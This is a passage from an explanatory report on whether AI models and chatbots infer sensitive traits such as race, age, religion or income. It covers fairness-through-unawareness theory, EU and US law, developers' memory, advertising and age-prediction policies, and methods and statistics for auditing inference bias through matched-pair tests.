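The main step of the proof is short. Let Y be the outcome, Ŷ the prediction, a the person's group and x the other inputs. If the model sees both x and a, its best prediction is E(Y | x, a). Averaging over everyone in the group gives:

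E(Ŷ | a) = E(E(Y | x, a) | a) = E(Y | a)

Each group's average prediction therefore equals its average outcome, so the model adds nothing to the gap. In the music example, women who fail the early test get a higher prediction than before, and the gap of 0.04 disappears.

But the theorem only guarantees that the gap will match the one in the training data, which may itself be unfair. Ashurst and colleagues also describe a model that learns to imitate human reviewers of CVs. The reviewers value maths and statistics degrees equally, at 5 points, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. If 80% of mathematicians are men and 80% of statisticians are women, a model that sees only the degree will give mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. The reviewers' bias against women becomes a penalty for statistics degrees, which also lowers the scores of men who have them. If the model also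 saw gender, it would give men 6 and women 4, and the gap between their average scores would rise from 0.72 points to 2, the same as the reviewers' own.

The table compares the examples, assuming the best possible predictor in each case. The CV gaps are in points, and the others are differences in probability or in the share of people predicted to pass.

| Example and loss | Gap in the training data | Gap with gender withheld | Gap with gender included |
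|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring test, squared error | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Hiring test, all-or-nothing | 0.012 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Music test, squared error | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Music test, all-or-nothing | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| CV scores from biased reviewers, squared error | 2 | 0.72 | 2 |

Including gender helps only in the music example under squared error, where the outcomes are fair and the inputs are biased. It makes things worse when the reviewers are biased. A developer who wants to apply the theorem must therefore first judge whether the training data is fair.

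The result also applies only to optimal predictors, as the incentive criteria do. It concerns group averages, so some individuals can be worse off. In the music example, the prediction for women who pass the early test falls slightly, from 0.905 to 0.903. Turning probabilities into yes-or-no decisions at a fixed threshold can also reintroduce the gap, as the all-or-nothing rows show.

### The case for leaving the trait out

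Critics of unawareness also argue that it wastes useful information. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) describes a case in which withholding the trait harms everyone. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a bank lends only to people with at least a 60% chance of repaying. Among people with one kind of credit record, 70% of group A and 30% of group B repay. With the other kind, the rates are reversed. If the bank knows each applicant's group, it can lend to half of each group. If it doesn't, every applicant seems to have a 50% chance of repaying, so nobody gets a loan and the bank earns nothing.

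Real data may rarely be this extreme. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, trained models with and without a protected attribute on US census data and Swiss unemployment records. The models predicted whether people had jobs, earned at least $50,000 or would find work. Leaving out the attribute never reduced accuracy by as much as 1% and sometimes increased it. It also cut the gap between groups' rates of favourable predictions, typically by 15% to 80%.

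Part of the explanation is that logistic regression, one of the two methods used, adds a fixed amount to a person's log-odds for belonging to a group. This changes the probability most near 0.5, where the model makes its yes-or-no decision. An amount that raises a probability from 0.90 to 0.95 would raise another from 0.50 to 0.68. In a simple model of income in New York, men needed an associate's degree to be classified as high earners, but women needed a master's. Dropping sex from the model removed this difference and lowered accuracy only from 70.0% to 69.9%.

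These findings are compatible with Ashurst and colleagues' theorem, which doesn't cover yes-or-no decisions. They also don't show that unawareness makes a model fair. Gaps usually remained after the attribute was removed, and removing race from the census data reduced the gap by only about 20%. Höltgen and Oliver say that unawareness is not a simple solution. They conclude only that a developer should have a good reason for including a protected attribute. That seems right when the training data reflects past discrimination and the system decides by applying a threshold.

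Defenders can also point to the privacy risks of collecting sensitive data. A company that uses the attribute as a model input needs it for every user. A service that asked all its users for their religion or sexual orientation would create a record that could leak or be used for something else, and some users would reasonably refuse to answer. Testing a model for gaps also requires the attribute, but a sample of volunteers may be enough. The privacy argument is therefore much stronger against using the trait as an input than against collecting any data on it. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law could allow or even require companies to collect such data, because without it nobody can check for proxy discrimination.

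Companies may also have legal reasons to keep their bias tests private. Swisher describes a lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. In May 2026, the court refused to give the plaintiff Workday's bias-testing data, after accepting that the company's lawyers had curated the data for legal advice. Law firms now recommend that employers run such tests through their lawyers. A company may therefore measure the gaps in its system but refuse to disclose them to an outside evaluator.

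### A chatbot has no column to delete

The lender could at least identify the column it was removing. A chatbot receives free text, in which sensitive traits may appear anywhere. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that this makes unawareness impossible for language models by design. Removing every sign of a trait can distort a text or make it incoherent. In languages with gendered nouns, such as Spanish and German, it might require new vocabulary. A user's language or dialect is also a cue to nationality, and it can't be removed without changing the user's words. Deleting only explicit statements of a trait is easier, but Zaman and Garimella found that a model could still infer traits from ChatGPT histories filtered this way.

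*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) defines unawareness for language models as producing the same output when the explicit mention of a social group is removed from the input. This is easy to test, but passing doesn't show that the model ignored the trait. Suppose a user writes, "As a woman, I'd like a novel to take on holiday with my husband." If the recommendation stays the same without the first three words, the model may have ignored gender, or "my husband" may have given it the same information. A model that uses the trait can pass more easily when the input contains more redundant cues.

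Some requests are also about the trait itself. If someone asks which painkillers are safe during pregnancy and a filter removes the mention of pregnancy, the model could recommend a drug that is unsafe for them.

Unawareness still helps when the system around the model adds structured data to the prompt. A developer can leave out the user's account name, location or stored profile, and check that they are absent. This removes some strong cues, especially from short conversations, but does not remove the cues in the user's own words.

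Ashurst and colleagues' remedy is also hard to apply to a chatbot. Their theorem concerns a predictor trained with the attribute as an input. Adding "the user is a woman" to the prompt of an existing model doesn't retrain it, and may bring out stereotypes. Pre-training uses log loss, which is well behaved, but an assistant usually has to give one answer, which brings back the all-or-nothing problem. If 51% of one group and 49% of another prefer a certain novel to the only alternative, an assistant that always names the likelier favourite will recommend that novel to everyone in the first group and the alternative to everyone in the second.

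Equal outputs are poor evidence that a model does not encode a trait, because training a model to treat groups equally can lead it to encode group membership. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) studied deep networks trained to give favourable predictions to different groups at equal rates. The networks often achieved this by encoding race or gender internally, and the more strongly the training enforced equality, the more accurately the researchers could recover the trait from the networks' internal states.

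The car insurance example suggests a more promising approach: measuring what matters directly. An assistant can often do this by asking what the user prefers, after which it has little to gain from guessing their gender or age. However, the user's answer could still serve as a proxy for such traits in a later conversation about something else, particularly if the assistant stores it in memory.

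## Deciding which inferences are acceptable

An auditor who finds that an assistant has guessed a user's religion still has to decide whether that was wrong. Three examples show how the possible standards differ:

- Someone describes chest pain in African American English and asks whether it can wait until Monday. The dialect is evidence of the user's race.
- Someone whose account gives an adult's date of birth often asks about homework after school hours. The pattern suggests that the user is under 18.
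- Someone who asked last week about paying rent late now wants ideas for a wedding present. The earlier question suggests a low income.

### Never guessing

On the strictest view, an assistant should never guess a sensitive trait that the user hasn't shared. The best argument for this is that people can't correct or refuse a guess they don't know about. Asking gives them that choice and usually produces better information. An assistant recommending a present can ask how much the user wants to spend, and one advising on chest pain can ask about the pain and the user's medical history, which matter far more to the advice than dialect does. Dialect may not even be a good basis for guessing race, since GPT-5.2 rarely identified Black users from it.

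Asking users their age works badly in the homework example, because a child who wants the adult version can lie. If the system doesn't guess, the developer has to either believe the stated age or demand proof of age from everyone.

The strict view also requires a distinction between guessing and ordinary reading. A user who writes "I'm 30 weeks along" hasn't used the word "pregnant", but an assistant that missed the meaning could give unsafe advice. Pre-training may also lead a model to encode traits whatever the developer intends, so a more realistic rule would forbid the assistant from using, storing or stating its guesses.

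### Guessing to serve the request

On a more permissive view, a guess is acceptable if it helps with what the user asked for. People expect a good shop assistant to notice things. Questions can also be intrusive. Someone short of money may not want to discuss it, and an AI assistant that includes some inexpensive presents in its list spares them the conversation. Monteiro and colleagues' study suggests that users often don't mind such guesses.

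Guessing a sensitive trait is hard to justify when asking a question, or giving an answer that suits everyone, would work about as well. In the chest pain example, a guess about ancestry might lead the assistant to consider sickle cell disease, which can cause chest pain and is more common among people of African descent. But the assistant could instead ask anyone with matching symptoms whether they have the disease.

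The main difficulty with this view is that a developer can describe almost any guess as a service to the user. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that encouraged susceptible users to do harmful things, and those users approved. A better test than approval is whether users would accept the guess if they could see it and the reason for it.

Age estimation doesn't fit this view well, because it often prevents users from getting what they asked for. It is justified by the harm it prevents, and that benefit has to outweigh the burden on adults whom the system mistakes for children.

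### Objecting only when important advice changes

Others object only when an inference changes advice on consequential matters, such as health, money, law or work. They can argue that a model that encodes race but gives everyone the same advice about chest pain hasn't denied anyone care. This standard is also the easiest to test. If the same symptoms get less urgent advice when the user writes in a different dialect, the assistant fails, and the auditor doesn't have to prove that it inferred race. Auditors can also skip low-stakes advice, such as suggestions for wedding presents, and concentrate on the errors that harm people most.

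However, a guess can do harm without changing any advice. For example, an assistant might record a user's likely sexual orientation in a memory that a relative later reads. Small effects can also add up, as when an assistant steers someone towards cheaper products for years. And some advice should change with the trait, such as advice about painkillers during pregnancy, so the standard has to allow differences that the user's actual situation justifies.

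When an assistant restricts what it will discuss with users it estimates to be minors, the error rates of those estimates matter. Suppose that minors hold 100 of 1,000 accounts, and a predictor flags 90% of minors and 5% of adults. It flags 90 minors and 45 adults, and misses 10 minors. A lower threshold might flag 97% of minors and 15% of adults. It would miss only three minors, but it would restrict 135 adults. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the restrictions prevent and how easily an adult can remove them.

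### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, proposed a legal standard that considers both the purpose of an inference and its consequences. They argue that data protection law fails to protect people from the new risks of inferences, many of which are unintuitive and impossible to verify. Their proposed right covers high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or could damage someone's reputation, are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. A company would have to explain in advance:

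- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is acceptable and relevant for the purpose
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person concerned could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

Using dialect to decide how urgent chest pain is would probably fail all three requirements. Age estimation has a much stronger purpose, but the company would have to show that the estimates are accurate enough. The guess about income probably wouldn't count as high-risk if it affected only a list of presents.

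The proposal works best when a company knows it is drawing an inference. A lender that builds a score for depression can justify it in advance, but a developer whose model learned to recognize depression while predicting text may not know there is anything to justify. Somebody would have to audit the model first.

### European data protection law

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to special categories of personal data. These include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. Genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation are also covered. An organization may process such data only under an exception, such as the person's explicit consent.

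Of the three guesses in the examples, only the one about race clearly concerns a special category of data under the GDPR. Age, sex and income are not special categories, but the GDPR's general rules on fairness and accuracy still apply to them.

In 2022 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that publishing data likely to disclose sexual orientation indirectly counts as processing sensitive data, as the law firm Wiggin explains. The case, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), concerned a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of private interests online. A declaration could name the official's spouse or partner, and a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation from the name.

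Under later judgments, an inference can be special-category data under Article 9 even if it is unintended, uncertain or wrong. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that orders for non-prescription medicines are health data even though customers may be buying for someone else.

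A legal commentary on Mondaq objects that, on this logic, almost any information could count as sensitive. The objection is particularly strong for chatbots, because a long conversation is likely to contain some hint of ethnicity, health or belief. None of these judgments concerned a guess that exists only in a model's activations, and they apply much more clearly to one that the system has written into a profile or memory.

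#### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. An earlier draft would have limited special categories to data that "directly reveals" a trait. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that data such as visits to a health clinic's website would have lost their protection. The Commission dropped this definition before it published the proposal.

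The tabled version instead added an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system because removing them would take disproportionate effort. The developer would still have to prevent those data from affecting outputs or reaching other people. The exception would therefore allow a model to encode some sensitive information, as long as the model doesn't use or state it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that the exception would weaken protection for inferred data, particularly in large and opaque systems.

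In March, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that a compromise text from the member states had removed several of the proposed changes to the GDPR, but that the provisions on AI development remained unresolved. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the package's two parts had diverged sharply by June. Negotiators had provisionally agreed on May 7 to the part that amends the AI Act. Unless the GDPR part becomes law, the Court's broad reading of Article 9 stands.

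### The AI Act

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act bans systems that categorize individuals from their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data come from the technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice. The ban could cover a voice assistant that analyses recordings to guess users' race, but probably not a chatbot that guesses it from typed dialect. Age is not on the list, so the article doesn't prohibit estimating someone's age from a selfie.

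The Act treats other systems intended to infer sensitive or protected attributes from biometric data as high-risk. The amended Act postpones the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Auditors may need sensitive data to test for bias. Article 10(5) of the original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They could do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they had to limit access to the special-category data and delete it afterwards. White & Case (2026) explain that the omnibus proposal replaced this provision with a new Article 4a. The new article would extend the allowance beyond high-risk systems, which could help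 people who audit ordinary chatbots. The EU's data protection bodies asked for strict limits, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The amendment has been in force since July 27, 2026, and an auditor should check the conditions in its final text before collecting data on anyone's religion or health.

### The position in the United States

US discrimination law mostly concerns particular kinds of decisions, such as hiring, housing and lending. Under the disparate impact rule in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer whose hiring practice disadvantages one racial group must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the employer can lose if it refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. The applicant doesn't have to show that a model inferred race. An employer that deliberately used a model's guess about race to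 reject someone would be engaging in disparate treatment.

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. An executive order of April 2025 made such enforcement a low priority, and in December 2025 the Department of Justice removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organizations that receive federal funds. The order did not repeal Title VII, so private lawsuits can continue. Some states have instead expanded protections. Illinois, for example, has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups.

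These laws would apply to few ordinary chatbot conversations, because a chatbot that suggests a lower salary to some users is not their employer, and one that suggests cheaper presents to some users has not made a decision about those users.

In the U.S., privacy protection comes mainly from state law. OpenAI's *U.S. State Privacy Laws* lists 19 states whose laws require specific disclosures in its privacy policy. Colorado's rules deal most directly with inference. They generally require a company to get consent before inferring someone's race, religion, health, sexual orientation or citizenship from other data. A company can make these inferences without consent about people over 13 if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and the company deletes the inference within 24 hours, doesn't share it and uses it only for that purpose. This comes close to allowing inference without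 consent only when it serves the person's request.

California's privacy law treats inferences that a company uses to build a profile of someone as personal information. It also lets people limit how companies use their sensitive information, but only when a company processes it to infer characteristics about them.

OpenAI's privacy policy uses almost the same words. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes it as saying that the company doesn't process sensitive personal data to infer characteristics about a consumer. The sentence briefly disappeared in 2026. WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* reports that OpenAI called the removal an error and restored a similar sentence. It also reports that OpenAI's policies don't explain which data the company considers sensitive.

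The promise restricts inferences from sensitive data but does not clearly restrict inferences about sensitive traits from ordinary data, such as guessing someone's religion from recipes and holiday dates.

### What developers' own rules cover

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contains a fairness rule that developers and users cannot override. When helping someone make a decision, the assistant should not show preference based on demographic details or protected traits unless the law or the context requires it. In the document's example, a user asks the assistant to score the same mathematical proof twice, once under the name Mike and once under Maria. Both should get a 5, and giving Maria 4.5 would break the rule.

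A model can pass this matched-pair test while encoding a guess about each student's gender. The fairness rule concerns what the assistant does with a trait, not whether it guesses the trait. OpenAI has since updated the document, but the summaries in its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the rule.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) relies more on factors for Claude to weigh than on fixed rules. It asks Claude to adjust its behaviour when there are signs that a user is a minor, but to avoid unfounded assumptions about age from indirect or inconclusive evidence. An auditor would have to decide what counts as inconclusive evidence before testing for compliance.

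Google's published guidance is closer to a rule about inference. When Google let its Gemini assistant draw on users' email and photos in January 2026, it said that Gemini aims to avoid making proactive assumptions about sensitive data such as health, but will discuss such data if the user asks. Outsiders can check whether Gemini states such an assumption, but they need other evidence to tell whether it has made one without stating it.

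#### Age prediction

OpenAI designed ChatGPT to infer users' ages, which they may not have given or may have given falsely. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the system uses signals such as general conversation topics, times of use and the age of the account to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. Its prediction can override the date of birth the user entered. Accounts it flags get extra protections, including limits on graphic violence and on sexual or violent roleplay. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) adds that the company defaults to the safer experience when it is not confident about someone's age.

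OpenAI tells users when a new prediction moves them to the teen version, and adults can correct a mistake through Persona, an outside company that checks a selfie or an identity document. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI stops predicting the user's age after verification. Users can therefore see and challenge this prediction, unlike most latent inferences. But to correct it, an adult has to hand over much more sensitive data than the system used to make it. OpenAI publishes no error rate in either article, so outsiders cannot tell how many adults the system mistakes for minors or how many minors it misses.

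#### Memory

In August 2026, Anthropic changed what Claude remembers between conversations. The company's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude doesn't save topics such as health, race, religion, politics and gender identity by default. Users can opt in, and Claude then notifies them each time it saves something sensitive. It never saves criminal history, immigration status or government identity numbers. The rule limits what Claude saves, but not what it infers during a conversation. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* notes that saved memory is separate from the feature that searches past chats, so an auditor should test both.

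OpenAI's descriptions of ChatGPT's memory are less consistent. One help article says the company trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks it to, but *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that such information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Users can select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but doesn't delete its source. They can also read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but it may leave out details. A trait's absence from ChatGPT's responses or the summary is therefore poor evidence that ChatGPT has forgotten it.

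With users' consent, auditors can check what a system has written down about them. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella used GPT-5 to label ChatGPT memories, including whether each contained special-category data under the GDPR. If auditors also have the original conversations, they could use the same method to check whether a memory contains traits that the user never stated.

#### Advertising

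OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the advertising system chooses them by "expected relevance and outcomes". It uses the current conversation and, if personalization is on, can also use past chats and memory. Choosing advertisements by expected outcomes creates an incentive to infer any trait that predicts a click or a purchase, even though OpenAI runs the advertising system separately from the model that writes the answers. Personalized advertisements were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

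OpenAI doesn't give advertisers users' conversations, and it doesn't place advertisements near sensitive topics such as health or politics. The second rule governs placement, and OpenAI's description of it doesn't explain whether a conversation about pregnancy could affect which advertisement the user sees a week later beside a question about furniture. A separate policy rules out targeting based on data synced from connected health accounts, but that data doesn't include everything a user might reveal about their health in an ordinary chat.

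Meta has used conversations with its assistant to personalize advertisements in most countries since December 2025. It says it excludes conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnicity, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. This is a stronger protection than keeping advertisements away from those topics, but people also reveal these traits when they discuss other things, as the predictions from Facebook Likes showed. Anthropic says Claude remains free of advertising, so the company avoids this incentive for now.

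### Recording a verdict

Auditors should choose a standard before they see the results, or they may be tempted to choose one that the model passes. If a model only encodes a trait, a reasonable default is to record this without treating it as a violation. If the model uses the trait, the developer should have to show that users would accept the purpose and that asking them would not work as well. Consequential advice should change only in response to facts the user has given, except for protective measures whose errors the developer has measured and users can correct. Storing or stating a guess about a special-category trait should require the user's permission. This standard is stricter than US law in most settings, but meeting it does not guarantee GDPR compliance.

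The auditor fills in one row for each combination of trait and purpose and enters every level for which there is evidence. The findings below are invented, and the last row is blank for a new case.

| Trait and cue | Purpose | Level reached | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, from dialect | Advice on chest pain | Used: less urgent advice for the same symptoms | Unacceptable |
| Age under 18, from topics and times of use | Limiting harmful content | Used and stated: the user receives a notice | Acceptable if the developer has measured the errors and adults can easily correct them |
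| Income, from a question about late rent | Ideas for a wedding present | Encoded: no change in the suggestions | No violation; test again if the model or its memory changes |
| Religion, from recipes and holiday dates | Choosing advertisements | Used: different advertisements for otherwise identical histories | Unacceptable without explicit consent |
| | | | |

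## Auditing a model through its answers

Outside auditors can usually send an assistant messages and read its replies, but they can't inspect its activations. Two procedures work with this limited access. In direct elicitation, the auditor asks the model to guess who wrote a message. In a matched-pair test, the auditor sends two versions of an ordinary request that differ in one cue and compares the answers. If users consent, auditors can also read what a chatbot has stored about them.

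### Asking the model to guess

Panda and colleagues call their audit of neutral questions DAIQ, for Demographic Attribute Inference from Questions. They gave 18 models 212 everyday questions on subjects such as finance, healthcare and travel. They told the models to reason step by step about each question's author and choose a gender (male or female), race (Black or White), income (low or high), location (urban or rural) and education level (low or high).

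For each trait, a model's score is its response rate, the share of questions for which it names a value instead of answering "unknown" or similar. The ideal score is zero. Accuracy does not affect the score, because the questions contain no information that could justify a guess.

GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed personal traits almost every time, while GPT-5 almost never did. Other models guessed only some traits. Qwen2.5-72B named a level of education for over 95% of the questions but seldom named a gender or race, so an audit limited to gender and race would have given it a good score.

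The models also had to give reasons for their guesses. For the question about going on a cruise, one model guessed that the author was female because it assumed women prefer to plan ahead, White because of who usually takes cruises, well-off because cruises cost money, and urban because cities are near cruise terminals. It inferred a high level of education because the author was seeking information, although every question in the set seeks information.

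The main objection to DAIQ is that the researchers told the models to guess. The prompt gave two options for each trait and left out "unknown", so a model had to depart from its instructions to get a perfect score. The response rate therefore measures how willing a model is to guess on request, not what it infers unasked. When Panda and colleagues changed the prompt to allow "unknown" and forbid stereotyping, most of the guesses disappeared, which shows how much the score depends on the instructions.

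Panda and colleagues also tested whether the guesses affect ordinary answers. They had three models answer each question once with no information about the user, once for a man and once for a woman. They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. If a model had guessed that a question's author was male, its neutral answer tended to be slightly closer to its answer for a man. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the average distances were 0.93 to the answer for a man and 0.96 to the answer for a woman, across 157 questions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they were 0.89 and 0.90, across 57 questions.

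Panda and colleagues interpret this as silent personalization, but the topic of the question could also explain it. Suppose a model associates software with men. If asked to infer the gender of a user who wrote a question about software, it will answer that the user is a man. Telling it that the user is a man will change its answer to the question very little, while telling it she is a woman may prompt it to add advice about women in technology. The answer it gives when told nothing about gender would then resemble the answer for a man, even if the model had not inferred the user's gender. A better test keeps the topic the same and changes only the cue about the user.

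### Designing a matched-pair test

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant gives less urgent advice about chest pain to people who write in African American English. The auditor writes pairs of messages that describe the same symptoms and ask the same question, one in that dialect and one in standard American English. For each message, the auditor records whether the assistant recommends seeing a doctor that day.

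An audit's result can depend on which cue it uses to signal a trait. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* tested three models on 14.8 million prompts that asked for health, salary or legal advice. The researchers signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement, and chose questions whose correct answers did not depend on race. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave clear racial gaps in opposite directions. An audit based on a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. Auditors should therefore test several cues and report each separately, because an average can hide opposite effects.

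Cues also change more than the identity they suggest. A name can imply social class as well as race, and an earlier conversation makes the prompt longer. In the same study, the reading level of the prompt predicted the answers in all nine combinations. Translating a message into another dialect changes its grammar and vocabulary, so a native speaker should check that the two versions mean the same thing.

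A neutral baseline shows which version of the request changed the answer. For names, this can be the same request with no name. Every message is in some dialect, so an auditor testing for dialect bias needs a different control, such as a version with a few typing errors that suggest nothing about race. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models for dialect bias and included a similar control. When the researchers replaced the statement about dialect with a trivial preference, their scoring method still produced non-trivial results. If a meaningless edit shifts the answers by four percentage points, a four-point shift between dialects is weak evidence of bias.

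Models can answer the same message differently each time, so the auditor should send each version several times. Each attempt needs a new conversation with memory turned off, or earlier answers may affect later ones. The auditor should also mix the versions instead of testing one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, because the company may update the model in between.

Whoever scores the replies should not know which version produced them. The auditor should write the scoring rule in advance and remove names or phrases that reveal the version. If a language model does the scoring, it should not see the user's message, because it may have the same bias the auditor is testing for. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate pairs of tweets with the same meaning in two dialects. The gaps between the dialects'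 ratings were larger when a model saw both tweets together, which is a reason to have a scoring model rate one reply at a time.

### How many answers an audit needs

Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which the assistant recommends same-day care for the two versions. To tell them apart, the auditor needs about n answers to each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of this size in 80% of audits. For rates of 50% and 60%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 answers per version. Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

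An audit that makes many comparisons needs more answers, because each comparison has to meet a stricter threshold. Suppose the auditor tests five traits on four kinds of advice, making 20 comparisons. With a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if the assistant treats everyone alike, assuming the comparisons are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.25% here.

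| Rates to tell apart | Answers per version, one comparison | Answers per version, 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 730 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 2,970 |
| 50% and 52% | 9,800 | 18,700 |

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. If an auditor sends one description of chest pain 385 times in each dialect, the result will be precise for that description but may not hold for any other. A better design uses many different requests and collects a few answers to each. The auditor can then calculate the difference between the answers to the two versions of each request and test whether the average difference is zero.

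### Dialect bias in older and newer models

The best-known matched-pair study of language models is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). It tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all of which are now old. The study adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Instead of a person listening to a recording, a model reads a text such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" or its equivalent in standard American English, then predicts what the speaker is like. The prompt never mentions race.

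The models associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". They matched its speakers to less prestigious jobs, and in a hypothetical murder trial they chose the death penalty more often for defendants who spoke it. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain these results.

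When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the answers were much more positive. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the strongest associations with African Americans were all positive, while those with the dialect were all negative. Both models had been trained with human feedback, which Hofmann and colleagues believe hid the prejudice without removing it. An audit that only asks a model for its views on a group could miss such a bias.

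But Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models to judge a speaker, so part of the objection to DAIQ applies here. A chatbot answering the same speaker's question about chest pain may never make such a judgment.

Kondapally and colleagues repeated the approach on three later models, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, using 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, and the researchers took the most common of five ratings. Tweets in African American English still scored lower on intelligence, politeness and articulation, and higher on aggression. Naming the dialect in the prompt increased the gaps. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier study, in which prompts that named African Americans rather than a dialect produced positive answers.

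A model could also respond differently to a dialect because it interprets that dialect less accurately. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. If the model gave worse advice because it misinterpreted the dialect, that would still be unequal treatment, but it would not require the model to infer anyone's race. An auditor can check for misinterpretation by asking the model to restate the symptoms in each version.

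### Identity or subject matter

Real conversations are more natural than translated tweets, but they differ from one another in many ways at once. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used 8,011 conversations from PRISM, a dataset of chats between language models and people who had reported their demographics. They placed each conversation before a fixed question about health, law, politics, government benefits or salary, then compared the model's answers across demographic groups. For yes-or-no questions, they read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the model, so they didn't need repeated sampling.

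Kearney and colleagues called a question sensitive if the difference between two groups was significant at the 5% level, so about 5% of questions should appear sensitive by chance. For Llama 3, nearly half of the medical questions were sensitive to whether the user was Black or White. The figures for non-binary users compared with men were closer to the 5% expected by chance, at around 10% to 20%.

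Both models tended to recommend medical attention more often to Black, Asian and Hispanic users than to White users with the same symptoms, and less often to older users than to younger ones. But they also recommended lower salaries to non-White users, although the largest average gap was only slightly over $400.

These comparisons controlled for some of the users' other demographics and for the type of conversation, but not for its topic. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore repeated much of the study in June 2026 with three other models and added topic to the analysis. They measured how much the advice differed between the two users in each pair of PRISM users. The table shows the average difference in the salaries that the model Gemma 3 recommended.

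| | Users from the same group | Users from different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Two people from the same group discussing the same topic got advice that differed by almost $1,500. Being from different groups added $25 to the difference if they discussed the same topic and $4 if they didn't. Discussing different topics added $194 if they were from the same group and $173 if they weren't. Topic therefore matters much more than group, but neither accounts for most of the variation. This may be partly because PRISM sorts conversations into only 22 broad topics.

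A model's answers can differ by users' age or region without the model guessing either, because some groups more often raise topics that affect its answers. Conversations about job hunting led to lower recommended salaries, and younger people discussed job hunting more often, which partly explains why they got slightly lower figures. Conversations about pets made the models more likely to recommend seeing a doctor, so people in Europe and the Americas, who mentioned pets more often, received that advice more often.

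However, topic does not seem to fully explain the influence of demographics on the advice. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to a statistical model of the advice, that influence typically fell by only about 15%. The rest could come from narrower topics, writing style or a real inference about the user.

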